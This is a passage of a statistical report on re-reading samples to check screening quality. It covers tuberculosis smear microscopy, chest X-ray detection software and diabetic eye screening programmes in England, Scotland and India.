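Knowing the first result probably also makes re-readers agree with it too often. The World Health Organization (WHO) summarizes a pilot in two Mexican states where unblinded re-reading of selected slides had estimated sensitivity at 99.7% and 98.9%. Four years later, blinded re-reading of random samples estimated it at 86.7% and 84.7%. The pilot changed both the slide selection and the blinding, so its results cannot show the effect of either change alone.

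In Tamil Nadu, five of the 12 centres had no errors. Selvakumar and colleagues judged that two of the other seven had a systematic problem, because only those two had made a major error, such as missing a strongly positive slide. Minor errors involve slides with one to nine bacteria in 100 fields, which even a careful technician may overlook. Focusing on major errors is a sensible way to set priorities, but the sample size of 96 assumes that every miss counts. If only major misses counted, the guidelines would expect at least 95% sensitivity, and verifying that with no errors allowed would take about 511 negative slides per centre.

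The re-readers made seven errors, six of which were missed bacteria, while the centres made nine, three of which were missed bacteria. Selvakumar and colleagues took the totals as a sign that the checking was sound, but CDC and APHL warn that when re-readers miss more positives than the centres do, the check underestimates the centres' misses. The umpire saw only slides on which the two readings differed, so a positive that both readers missed went undetected. If re-readers find only half the errors, a centre at the 80% limit has about a 30% chance of passing.

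### How often a good centre fails

Allowing no errors keeps the sample small but makes the test very harsh on good laboratories. The figures below assume perfect re-readers, no false positives and 10% positive slides. The last column uses the guidelines' larger sample for an acceptance number of one.

| Centre's true sensitivity | Negatives that are wrong | Chance of failing: 96 slides, no errors allowed | Chance of failing: 160 slides, one error allowed |
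|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.78% | 91% | 91% |
| 90% | 1.23% | 66% | 53% |
| 95% | 0.58% | 40% | 21% |
| 98% | 0.23% | 18% | 4% |

A centre that finds 95% of positive slides is doing very well, since the guidelines put agreement on the faintest positives at only 30% to 50%. It would still fail in two years out of five. Allowing one error halves that risk but requires 64 more slides. The 5% in the formula limits the chance of passing a bad centre but not the chance of failing a good one, so a programme that wants to limit false alarms has to set that limit separately and accept a larger sample.

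Van Rie, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2008), in *Sputum Smear Microscopy*, tested the method at 13 laboratories that handled 45% of Kinshasa's smears, with 57 slides from each. The national reference laboratory re-read the slides blind, and an institute in Antwerp decided the disputed ones. Readings differed on 77 of the 741 slides. The institute attributed 67 of these discrepancies to the local laboratories and ten to the reference laboratory.

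Eight of the 13 laboratories had at least one major error, which is unacceptable under the strictest interpretation in the guidelines. Four were unacceptable under the most lenient interpretation. Van Rie and colleagues concluded that most of the laboratories needed further investigation even under the lenient interpretation, which calls for an evaluation after one or two missed strong positives. They also complained that the guidelines' directions on interpretation can be confusing.

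Chance alone probably does not explain the Kinshasa failures. Visitors to the laboratories found that half had inadequate light for their microscopes and half did not heat the stain properly. All the technicians then took a five-day course, and each laboratory received new microscopes. Nine months later, ten of the 13 laboratories had major errors. The course may have had no lasting effect, but the samples were sized to separate acceptable from unacceptable laboratories, and Van Rie and colleagues point out that samples this small cannot detect modest improvements.

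### Why a failure should start an inquiry

If one centre in ten has a sensitivity of 80% and the rest have 95%, a rule allowing no errors in 96 slides would fail about 45% of all centres. Only a fifth of the failing centres would have the lower sensitivity. Even among centres that failed two years running, the share would be only 37%. A programme that retrained or closed centres because they failed would mostly be doing so to centres with 95% sensitivity.

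CDC and APHL therefore treat a single error as a warning that needs investigation. An isolated false positive often comes from a clerical mistake or from collecting the wrong slide, while a run of missed positives can result from weak stain, a bad microscope or too much work. The guidelines recommend visiting the laboratory and returning disputed slides so that the technicians can see what they missed or show what they saw. A standard procedure from the Stop TB Partnership likewise uses re-reading to screen for substandard performance, and staff then identify and solve the problem.

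This takes staff and time, and Kinshasa had trouble with both. Sending slides to two higher laboratories delayed the results, and the national programme had been giving no feedback to 86% of the sites. Van Rie and colleagues say an untreated patient with a positive smear infects 10 to 15 people a year, so a slow inquiry can lead to more infections. They suggested lowering the required sensitivity from 80% to 70% where conditions are poor, so that supervisors could concentrate on the worst laboratories. If 10% of slides are positive, this would cut the sample to 57 slides and lower the chance of wrongly failing a laboratory with 95% sensitivity from 40% to about 26%. But a laboratory with 80% sensitivity would then pass about a quarter of the time, up from less than a tenth.

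### Software that scores chest X-rays

Many programmes now screen for tuberculosis with chest X-rays and software that scores each image. People who score above a threshold provide sputum for a laboratory test, often Xpert, which detects the bacterium's genetic material. People who score below it are usually not given this test, so the programme has no record of the cases it misses among them.

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, showed part of this gap when they screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR, a program that scores images from 0 to 1. The manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5. The researchers used that threshold for the first month, then lowered it to 0.2, and used 0.1 from the sixth month on. Of the 7,219 people with valid Xpert results, 382 tested positive. Among the 4,587 who had scored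 between 0.1 and 0.5, 55 (1.2%) tested positive, none of whom would have had an Xpert test under the manufacturer's threshold.

However, nobody tested the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1, who made up 83% of those screened. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive, based on another Ugandan study, which tested everyone. A threshold of 0.1 then has a sensitivity of 89.9%. If the share was 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity falls to 74.5%. The two assumptions imply about 44 and 132 missed cases, respectively.

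Testing a random sample of the low scorers could settle the question, and lot quality assurance sampling can be used to set the sample size. If 0.3% is the unacceptable rate and no positives are allowed, 997 tests would be enough, but the sample would still fail 63% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%. Testing 5,000 people and allowing up to eight positives would be better. The sample would then pass only about 4% of the time if the true rate were 0.3%, and fail about 7% of the time if it were 0.1%. That is a lot of testing to find a few cases, but it is fewer tests than the study ran on people above the threshold.

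Other researchers have tested some low scorers by not relying on X-rays alone to choose whom to test. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, pooled five community studies from South Africa. Three took sputum from people with symptoms or risk factors such as HIV, whatever their X-rays looked like. In the pooled data, the program CAD4TB found 90% of confirmed cases only when the threshold was 5 out of 100, far below the developer's 50. At that threshold, it correctly cleared just 45% of people without tuberculosis. Low scorers with no symptoms or known risk factors mostly remained untested, so even this result may overstate the program's accuracy.

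Scott and colleagues also estimated that giving everyone the sputum test would cost $4,698 for each case found and treated, compared with $2,207 to $3,745 if only people flagged by the software were tested. The diagnostic yield would be 65% with universal testing and 40% to 59% with the software. The higher cost makes universal testing hard to sustain as a routine, which strengthens the case for testing a random sample of the people the software does not flag.

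Without such a sample, analysts have to rely on assumptions. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms (2024)* tried six ways of handling untested people in a national survey in Lesotho, which had taken sputum only from participants with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray.

### What a laboratory test adds to a second look

An expert who re-reads an X-ray sees the same image as the software. If the disease has not yet changed the lungs enough to show, both will call the image normal, and the software's result will count as correct. A sputum test gives evidence from outside the image. The same problem arose with microscope slides in Kinshasa, where the reference laboratory found 26% of the discrepancies only after it had stained the slides again, because a second reader cannot see bacteria that never took up the stain.

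Laboratory tests also miss cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone with drug-resistant tuberculosis, and collected sputum alongside the first X-ray. Of 23 people who had the disease at the start, a single routine sample found seven. Finding the other 16 took two or three more samples, for which staff had to induce coughing. One routine sample missed 70% of the cases, close to the share of errors that second readers missed in the American cervical trial, so a programme relying on it would need the same kind of correction. More than 30% of the people who scored above the recommended thresholds but tested negative on the routine sample were diagnosed later, from the extra samples or during follow-up, so some of the software's apparent false alarms were early or missed disease.

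Some people cannot cough up sputum. In Uganda, about a tenth of people asked for a sample did not provide one. Sputum tests for tuberculosis also cannot detect a lung tumour that the software passed as normal, but a radiologist might notice it.

The two checks measure different things, and a programme can combine them at low cost. It can test sputum from a random sample of people with low AI scores to estimate how many cases it misses, then ask a radiologist to re-read the X-rays of those who test positive, mixed with other X-rays so that the radiologist doesn't know the test results. If the radiologist sees signs of disease, better software or a lower threshold might have caught the case. If the radiologist also reads the X-ray as normal, retraining the software on expert readings is unlikely to help, and the programme would need to choose some people for sputum testing by symptoms or exposure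 instead.

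## Diabetic eye screening in the United Kingdom: re-reading 10% of normal results

In England, people grade every photograph in the diabetic eye screening programme, and a second grader re-reads a random 10% of the results that the first grader called normal. A proposal before the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, would replace the first grader with software and keep the 10% check. Programmes have used that check to supervise individual staff, but under the proposal it would become the main safeguard on software that reads the whole country's images.

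### England's grading pathway

Screening staff widen the patient's pupils with drops and take two photographs of each eye. Graders record retinopathy on a scale from R0 (none) through R1 and R2 (pre-proliferative) to R3 (proliferative). They add M1 if the disease affects the macula, the part of the retina responsible for fine vision, or M0 if it doesn't. R2, R3 and M1 are "referable", meaning the patient may need closer monitoring or hospital treatment.

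The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) describes the screening pathway. A first grader reads every patient's images. Those that show R3 or are ungradable go straight to a senior grader, who decides on referral. A second grader reads all other images that the first grader called abnormal, plus a random 10% of the image sets graded R0M0, and an arbitration grader settles disagreements. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second grader doesn't know the first grade. Patients with no referable disease return after 12 months, or after 24 months if they have had two such results in a row, so a missed case may not be re-examined for two years.

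### Where the 10% came from

*The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015), the programme's guide for supervising graders, explains that the sample identifies first graders who miss signs of retinopathy. The screening software draws the sample automatically. A senior grader regularly reviews each first grader's results, expects more than 90% agreement, and investigates missed cases of referable disease. The programme can re-read a larger fraction of normal results from someone who is still training or who seems to be missing disease.

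The guide gives no statistical derivation of the 10%, and Macdonald and colleagues mention only "quality control purposes". The figure may be a convenient round number, like the 10% of negative smears that American laboratories re-screen.

Taylor and Widdowson derive a sample size for a different check, the online tests that graders take regularly. The tests use images whose correct grade three experts have agreed, and adequate performance means a sensitivity above 85%. In one of the guide's calculations, 30% of the test images show referable disease and a grader reads 218 sets a year. The programme then has an 80% chance of identifying an inadequate grader and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a good one.

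Those 218 sets include about 65 diseased cases. If 0.4% of normal results were wrong, a random sample would need about 16,000 normal results to include as many diseased cases. Test sets therefore take much less grading to show whether someone can recognize disease, but the guide warns that a good test score does not show how well a person performs in live grading.

The 10% sample provides little evidence about one human grader, as it does about one cytotechnologist. A grader who reads the required minimum of 1,000 image sets a year might call 650 of them normal, and a colleague would re-read only 65. The same fraction provides much more evidence about software, because every re-read image in the country tests the same reader.

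### The 2024 proposal

Under the proposal, software would sort patients into low risk and high risk. Second graders would read every image set that the software flagged or could not grade, along with a random 10% of those it passed. Arbitration would work as it does now. Macdonald and colleagues also discuss a more cautious arrangement in which the software filters images before the first grader, and flagged images still go through every level of human grading.

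The committee had already reviewed the idea in 2021. It found evidence that one program, EyeArt v2.1, was safe and cost-effective, but judged the evidence as a whole too weak to support widespread use.

### Scotland's automated grader

Scotland has used an automated grader called iGradingM since 2011 (Macdonald and colleagues) or 2012 (WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*, 2020). The program checks whether the photographs are clear enough to grade and looks for signs of retinopathy. If it finds none, the patient goes back to routine recall without a person grading the images. This happens to about 40% of patients, and people grade the rest.

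The programme asked for a large audit before it adopted the software. *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2013) describes running the software on 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients. People had already graded the images, and clinical experts served as arbitrators.

For the years since, WHO describes continuous internal quality checks and an external test twice a year. In the test, all graders, including the automated one, grade up to 100 images over about a month. WHO does not say what fraction of images the internal checks sample. The UK National Screening Committee's account of the Scottish pathway mentions no random re-reading of images that the software passes. If Scotland re-reads a fixed share of them, it does not seem to have published the figure.

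The external test cannot replace such a sample. Goatman, Philip and colleagues (2013) report on its first two rounds, in 2008 and 2010, which used the same 100 images. Graders' sensitivity in 2008 ranged from 60% to 100%, with a median of 92.5%. Repeating the images is a fair way to see whether people have improved. But unchanged software should produce the same result for the same image every time, so a repeated set could reveal a faulty update but not changes in cameras or patients. Even a new set of 100 would not show how many of the patients sent home last month had disease, because the organizers choose the images.

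The lack of re-read images has also made it harder to judge a replacement for the current software. In *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland’s diabetic eye screening programme*, Fleming, Mellor and colleagues used data from 179,944 patients between 2006 and 2016, but they had quality-assurance grades for only 744 images and relied on the programme's routine grades for most of their analysis. Measured against those routine grades, their new software detected 98.5% of referable disease. It would leave about 44% of screening episodes for people to grade, compared with roughly 60% under the current software.

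Once iGradingM was in service, the routine grade for an image it passed as normal was presumably its own. The new program could therefore have agreed with some routine grades because both programs missed the same disease. Re-reading a random sample of each year's normal results would have provided an independent standard.

### How the programs performed on English images

An evaluation published in 2021 tested EyeArt v2.1 on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from three English programmes. The software flagged 95.7% of the episodes that human graders had judged referable or ungradable, including all with proliferative disease. Using it could have halved the graders' workload.

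*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. The researchers invited 25 companies to submit software, and eight agreed. They ran all eight programs on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening encounters in North East London in 2021 and 2022. None of the companies had used these images for training or had access to the human grades. The reference reading was the final human grade for the patient's worse eye. The table gives results for five of the programs, and its sensitivities exclude ungradable cases.

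| | NEC | EyeArt v3.0.0 | EyeCheckup AI | MONA | Retmarker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all encounters flagged | 73.5% | 48.5% | 64.9% | 22.8% | 32.7% |
| Sensitivity for referable disease | 98.7% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| White patients | 99.1% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| Black patients | 98.2% | 98.5% | 94.2% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| South Asian patients | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.1% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
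| Under 30 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.3% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| 75 and over | 97.9% | 97.5% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 81.9% |

All eight programs were good at finding serious disease, flagging between 96.7% and 99.8% of R2 cases and between 95.8% and 99.5% of R3 cases. They differed mainly on mild retinopathy with maculopathy, where sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%.

EyeArt's sensitivity varied by less than one percentage point across the three ethnic groups in the table, while Retmarker's was seven percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients. Age affected some programs more than ethnicity did, and it also affected human graders. Those who read the images first recognized active proliferative disease as referable in 99.4% of patients under 30 but only 91.7% of those aged 75 and over, probably because cataracts and small pupils make the photographs less clear.

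False alarm rates varied more by ethnicity. EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 35.8% of White patients. A false alarm at this stage leads to human grading, not a hospital visit, so it mainly adds work for staff.

The 10% rule weakens the reference reading because only one person had read about 90% of the image sets that first graders called normal. If that person and the software both missed the disease, the study counted the software as correct. If only the software spotted it, the study counted a false alarm. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the human graders in any comparison. Because the re-read tenth was chosen at random, researchers could partly correct for this by counting each re-read normal result ten times and leaving out the other normal results.

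### The March 2026 review

The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers concluded that three of the eight programs (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC) matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups. All three had lower specificity than human graders. England is considering having software read first, followed by human second graders and arbitrators. The reviewers found no study that compared the final grades from this arrangement with those from an all-human pathway. They also found no British study of cost-effectiveness published since 2020. Rudnicka and colleagues cite their own earlier estimate that software could save the NHS £8–10 million a year if it screened about 2 million people.

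The review recommends an in-service evaluation, meaning a trial within the working programme, with results for each screening centre and by age, sex and ethnicity. It also suggests re-reading more than 10% of normal results, at least temporarily, so that the trial does not miss sight-threatening disease. Monitoring would have to continue afterwards because manufacturers regularly update their software.

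The UK National Screening Committee opened a public consultation on 11 May 2026 and confirmed that it did not recommend automated grading at that time (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye*, 2026). The consultation closed on 3 August, and the committee does not appear to have issued a new recommendation by early December.

### Grader time against missed disease

The example below estimates how much protection re-reading 10% of normal results would give if 1 million people were screened. England screened just over 1 million people in 2020/21, a year disrupted by the pandemic, and held more than 2.2 million screening appointments in 2017/18. The counts in the example would roughly double in a year as busy as 2017/18.

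Suppose the software performs as EyeArt did in North East London. It flags 48.5% of patients and passes the other 515,000 as normal. About 0.4% of those passed, or 2,060 people, have referable disease. Suppose also that second graders have a sensitivity of 85%, the programme's threshold, and take two minutes for each image set. The two minutes is an assumption. Taylor and Widdowson decline to set a standard time because it depends on the images, the patient's notes and the speed of the computer.

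| Sampling fraction | Image sets re-read | Grader hours | Misses caught | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,150 | 172 | 18 | 2,042 |
| 10% | 51,500 | 1,717 | 175 | 1,885 |
| 100% | 515,000 | 17,167 | 1,751 | 309 |

The hours do not include arbitration. If graders re-read 10% of normal results, the programme would still send home 91.5% of the people whose disease the software missed. That figure would be 90% even if the graders caught every error in the sample. It could also be higher than 91.5%. If the graders caught only 27% of the errors in the sample, as the American laboratories did when they re-screened smears, they would find 56 cases instead of 175.

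Catching one missed case takes about ten hours of grading, whatever fraction of normal results graders re-read. Most of these cases would be mild, since about 95% of EyeArt's misses in the London data were mild retinopathy with maculopathy. Only about 100 of the 2,060 missed patients would have R2 or R3, and finding one of them through random re-reading would take around 200 hours.

A 10% sample is ample for measuring the national error rate. The 175 detected misses, corrected for the graders' sensitivity, would put the rate between about 0.34% and 0.46%. A 1% sample would give a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%, which is probably enough to reveal a doubling. But 10% may be too small for serious disease, because it would find only about eight R2 or R3 cases, and chance alone could make that anything from three to 15. This is a reason for a larger sample in the first year or two.

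The choice of software matters far more to patients than the sampling fraction does. If England used MONA at the setting tested in London, the software would flag only 22.8% of patients for human grading, less than half as many as EyeArt would. But it would also mark about 19,000 people with referable disease as normal, compared with about 2,000 for EyeArt. Re-reading a tenth of MONA's normal results would catch fewer than 2,000 of those 19,000.

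Checks on selected patients can also find more disease than random re-reading. Rudnicka and colleagues tried sending every patient with vision of 6/12 or worse to a human grader, whatever the software found. This raised the lowest sensitivity among the eight programs from 83.7% to 87%, and the share of patients needing human grading from 23–74% to 35–77%, depending on the program. The results for patients with good vision were somewhat reassuring. Among the 18,887 who had referable disease, each program missed between five and 24 who needed urgent referral.

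### What changes for the second graders

In North East London, about 65% of encounters ended with a grade of R0M0. At that proportion, replacing first graders with EyeArt would cut total human readings by more than 60% but increase second graders' workload by about 30%. For every million image sets that first graders now read, second graders read about 410,000, ignoring the few abnormal images that skip the second grader. With EyeArt, second graders would read about 535,000 and first graders would read none.

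Those extra images would at least keep second graders from guessing the software's result, provided that their screens hide it. EyeArt flagged 26.4% of the encounters that people graded R0M0, so second graders would see about 170,000 flagged sets with nothing visibly wrong, along with about 50,000 from the random sample of images the software passed. Macdonald and colleagues warn of anchoring bias, the tendency to rely on information one has already been given, and want researchers to measure its effect on second graders.

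The 90% agreement standard would also need to change. EyeArt missed 15.5% of patients with background retinopathy and no maculopathy, who need no referral. About 6% of its normal results would therefore show some retinopathy, nearly all of it mild. That is well within the standard, and the software could miss nine times as many referable cases as it does now and still meet it. A limit that counts only missed referable disease would be much more informative.

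### Small clinics and patient groups

A small clinic learns little from re-reading 10% of its normal results. If it screens 2,000 people a year and the software classes 1,030 of them as normal, graders re-read 103. At the national miss rate, they would find no errors in about 70% of years. If a camera fault tripled the miss rate to 1.2%, they would still find none about 35% of the time. By the rule of three, and allowing for graders' 85% sensitivity, a year with no errors found is compatible with a miss rate as high as 3.4%. To re-read 1,000 image sets, the clinic would have to include almost all of a year's normal results or continue re-reading 10% for about ten years.

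The same difficulty affects small groups of patients in large programmes. North East London recorded 4,219 encounters with people under 30 in two years, or about 2,100 a year. If the software classified half of these as normal, the 10% sample would include about 105 a year, no more than at the small clinic. Larger groups are only somewhat easier to monitor. The area had about 17,000 encounters a year with Black patients, and re-reading a tenth of the normal results might find two or three misses, too few to distinguish a miss rate of 0.4% from one of 0.6%.

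Comparing clinics might reveal a problem sooner. Public Health England's *New report to quality assure national grading in diabetic eye screening* (2019) announced a national report that would use providers' quarterly data to identify those with unusual grading results. If software did the first reading, a clinic whose share of flagged images suddenly dropped would be worth investigating, even if its few re-read images had all been graded correctly.

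Varying the sampling fraction between clinics would also help. Reducing the national fraction from 10% to 5% would save about 860 grader hours a year in the example, and analysts could still estimate the miss rate as between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. Those hours would be enough to re-read every normal result at 25 clinics of the size described above. Analysts would then have to weight each result according to its clinic's sampling fraction.

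## Google's retinal software in India: a fixed sample every quarter

Experts re-read about 400 images a quarter, both flagged and normal, to monitor Google's ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment) software at Aravind Eye Hospitals. England's rule instead sets the share of normal results that experts re-read. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report on how any approved eye-disease AI has performed since its release.

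### A fixed number of images

Between January 2019 and July 2023, Aravind's 45 sites contributed 4,537 images to the analysis, one per patient. Brant and colleagues put the number of patients screened in the state of Tamil Nadu at more than 600,000, which makes the sampling fraction about 0.76%. The true fraction may be higher. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, from October 2024, gives 600,000 as the number of screenings worldwide, and Google's earlier *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* gives a worldwide total of just over 200,000 patients. If Aravind had screened only 200,000 people by July 2023, the fraction would be 2.3%.

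The uncertainty hardly matters, because precision depends on the number of images re-read. A fixed number is attractive for this reason. Google says its partners aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. At 400 images a quarter, experts would re-read 16,000 images in that time, compared with 600,000 under a 10% rule, and each quarter's estimate would be about as precise as it is today.

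The re-reading takes a modest amount of expert time. Three graders each reading 4,537 images makes 13,611 readings. At two minutes per reading, the time assumed in the English example, that is about 450 hours over four and a half years, not counting time spent settling disagreements.

A fixed sample size complicates the pooled results. A quarter with 10,000 patients supplies as many images as a quarter with 50,000, so in a growing programme, early patients count for too much. Analysts can correct this by weighting each quarter by the number of patients screened.

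### What the graders found

The main analysis covers severe and proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. A second analysis covers all sight-threatening disease, which also includes macular oedema, swelling near the centre of the retina.

| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | All sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among gradable images | 146 (3.7%) | 398 (10.1%) |
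| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 97.0% (92.6–99.2%) | 95.9% (93.0–97.4%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 96.4% (95.7–97.0%) | 94.9% (94.1–95.7%) |
| Share of flagged images that had the disease | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Share of cases not referred | 0% | 3.7% |

ARDA graded four of the severe or proliferative cases as moderate. Aravind refers moderate cases too, so none of the 146 patients would have gone home without a referral. A count of 131 out of 135 fits both the 97.0% and its interval, whereas 142 out of 146 would be 97.3%. The software therefore probably could not grade about 11 of these images, and ungradable images also lead to a referral.

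A missed-referral rate of 0% in 146 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that ARDA has led to at least 22,200 referrals for severe or proliferative disease since 2019. They calculated this as 3.7% of 600,000 patients, assuming no misses. If the true missed-referral rate were 2%, about 450 of those 22,200 people would not have been referred.

The missed referrals in the sample were all for macular oedema. The 3.7% is about 15 patients, and with so few the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. If the 3.7% rate held across 600,000 patients, the software would have failed to refer roughly 2,200 people with sight-threatening disease. Ophthalmologists could have caught some of these cases, because they examined every patient at the tertiary hospitals and remotely reviewed the cases from the vision centres. The diabetes clinics had no such check,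 so a missed referral was most dangerous there.

Even the count of missed oedema is uncertain, because a flat photograph does not show swelling. The graders looked for hard exudates, yellowish deposits of leaked fat, within one disc diameter of the macula (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). If a patient had swelling without exudates, both the graders and ARDA could miss it. An optical coherence tomography scan, which shows the retina in cross-section, is a better test, but screening clinics don't have the equipment.

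### What one quarter can show

The 146 severe or proliferative cases came from about 18 quarters, an average of eight a quarter. If ARDA flags all eight, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/8), or only 69%, by the calculation used earlier for a clean sample. The table gives the same limit for longer periods, and the chance of finding no misses in the sample if sensitivity had fallen to 90%.

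| Images pooled | Severe or proliferative cases | Lower limit if ARDA flags them all | Chance of no misses at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| One year | 32 | 91% | 3% |
| Two years | 64 | 95% | 0.1% |
| One average site, whole period | 3 | 37% | 73% |

A single miss is no more informative. It would lower the quarter's observed sensitivity to 87.5%, but 22% of quarters would have at least one miss even if the true sensitivity were still 97%.

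Sensitivity could realistically fall by a few points. In *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020) studied deep-learning software from the same developer over two rounds of screening in Thailand. According to Brant and colleagues' summary, sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second. The second round may have had fewer obvious cases because the first had already found them.

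To detect a fall from 97% to 90%, a programme must decide how often it will tolerate a false alarm and how likely it wants to be to notice a real decline. The second quantity is the test's power. With a 5% limit on false alarms and 80% power, the usual formula is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.97 × 0.03) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ 0.07]²,

which gives 58 diseased cases. The bell curve behind the formula is again a poor fit, and an exact binomial calculation gives 66 cases, with an alarm if ARDA misses five or more. At eight cases a quarter, collecting 66 takes about two years.

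Even this assumes the programme already knows the normal sensitivity is 97%. If it has to estimate that figure from an earlier sample, it needs about 150 diseased cases in each period, roughly as many as Aravind had in the whole study (146).

Collecting 66 cases in one quarter would take about 2,050 images from Aravind, compared with the roughly 250 it contributed. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find advanced disease. It took 31 images, and so 93 expert readings, to find each severe or proliferative case. Healthy eyes are plentiful, so one quarter's images are enough to measure specificity to within about 2.5 percentage points. Monitoring would therefore reveal a rise in false alarms long before a similar rise in missed disease.

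### Pooling quarters and sites

Pooling quarters makes the estimate more precise but delays the alarm. Suppose the programme tests the latest 66 cases every quarter and sensitivity suddenly drops to 90%. After one quarter, only eight of the 66 cases date from after the drop, and the chance of an alarm is 11%. The chance rises to 42% after a year and reaches 80% only when newer cases have replaced nearly all the older ones. If Google updated the software during those two years, the pooled figure would also mix results from two versions.

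A second rule could catch sudden failures. If the programme investigated whenever ARDA missed two or more severe cases in a quarter, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. Each quarter, it would have a 74% chance of noticing a fall to 70% but only a 19% chance for a fall to 90%. Eight cases are enough to reveal a collapse but too few to reveal a gradual decline, so it makes sense to use both rules.

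A measure closer to patient harm would also help, such as the share of all sight-threatening cases that ARDA fails to refer. About 22 of these cases appear each quarter. By the same method, detecting a fall in the referred share from 96.3% to 89.3% would take 84 cases, or about a year's worth.

Pooling sites can hide a local failure. If a damaged camera cut sensitivity at one average site from 97% to 50%, sensitivity across all 45 sites would fall by only about one percentage point. The average site supplied 101 images and three severe or proliferative cases in four and a half years, and at that rate it would need more than 90 years to collect 66 cases.

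To monitor single sites, the programme has to rely on measures that don't require an expert, such as the share of images ARDA cannot grade. If ARDA screened 600,000 patients at 45 similar sites, each site had about 730 patients a quarter, enough to measure that share to within three percentage points. A sudden rise in the share would be a reason to inspect the camera and re-read more of that site's images.

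### Why three readers

ARDA makes so few errors that a single expert's mistakes could outnumber them. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), Google researchers and their clinical partners had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs independently, then discuss every image on which they differed until they agreed. Measured against the agreed grades, each specialist alone had a specificity of 99% for moderate or worse retinopathy, but a sensitivity of 74% to 82%. A majority vote of the three raised sensitivity to 88%. The specialists identified nearly 12% of the cases only in discussion.

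Suppose one specialist with 78% sensitivity and 99% specificity re-read 1,000 of Aravind's gradable images, of which about 141 would show moderate or worse disease. The specialist would find 110 of the 141 and wrongly mark about nine others as diseased. Software that graded every image correctly would appear to miss those nine, so its measured sensitivity would be about 93%. One reader's mistakes could therefore look like the decline in performance that the programme is meant to detect.

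*Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports a similar result for 864 patients from an Indigenous primary care service in Perth, Australia. Judged against a panel of three specialists, another retina specialist working alone had a sensitivity of 87.1% for disease that was more than mild, and the software had a sensitivity of 98.0%.

Readers can resolve disagreements online instead of meeting in person. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which specialists take turns reviewing disputed images online until they agree. Five panels graded the same 499 images, and the four remote panels agreed closely with the one that met in person. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Giving the specialists a checklist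 of features to grade reduced the number of rounds of review.

Aravind's reference is probably somewhat weaker than these because its graders were board-certified ophthalmologists from the United States, not necessarily retina specialists. When Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote of three ophthalmologists with the specialists' agreed grades, the most common cause of error was missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of retinopathy. ARDA graded 264 of Aravind's images as mild, while the ophthalmologists graded only 126 as mild. Most of the difference may be overgrading by the software, but some of it could be early disease that the graders missed.

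### Images without agreement

Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Disagreement is much more common when disease is present. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists graded images from 335 screening visits. They agreed on the severity in only two of the 36 patients who had more than mild disease. Dropping every image with an initial disagreement would have removed nearly all of these patients from the study. The loss at Aravind must have been far smaller, because the graders there could first try to resolve their disagreements.

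The disagreements also tend to arise in cases where the grade affects a decision. Krause and colleagues found that specialists often disagreed over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. If the eye shows nothing else, a microaneurysm means mild disease and a haemorrhage means moderate disease, and at Aravind that difference decides whether the patient gets a referral. The specialists also used different definitions of macular oedema at first. Some counted exudates up to two disc diameters away instead of one.

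Other researchers drop disputed images too. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* excludes cases on which two readers disagree because they have no valid label. That is a fair reason not to score an image, but the patient still had to be referred or sent home. Dropping disputed images can also have a large effect on measured accuracy. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people grading knee X-rays without AI were 60.4% accurate against the original labels and 78.4% accurate against an independent reference standard that kept only 27 unambiguous images out of 50. The new standard also changed some labels, so dropping images accounts for only part of the rise.

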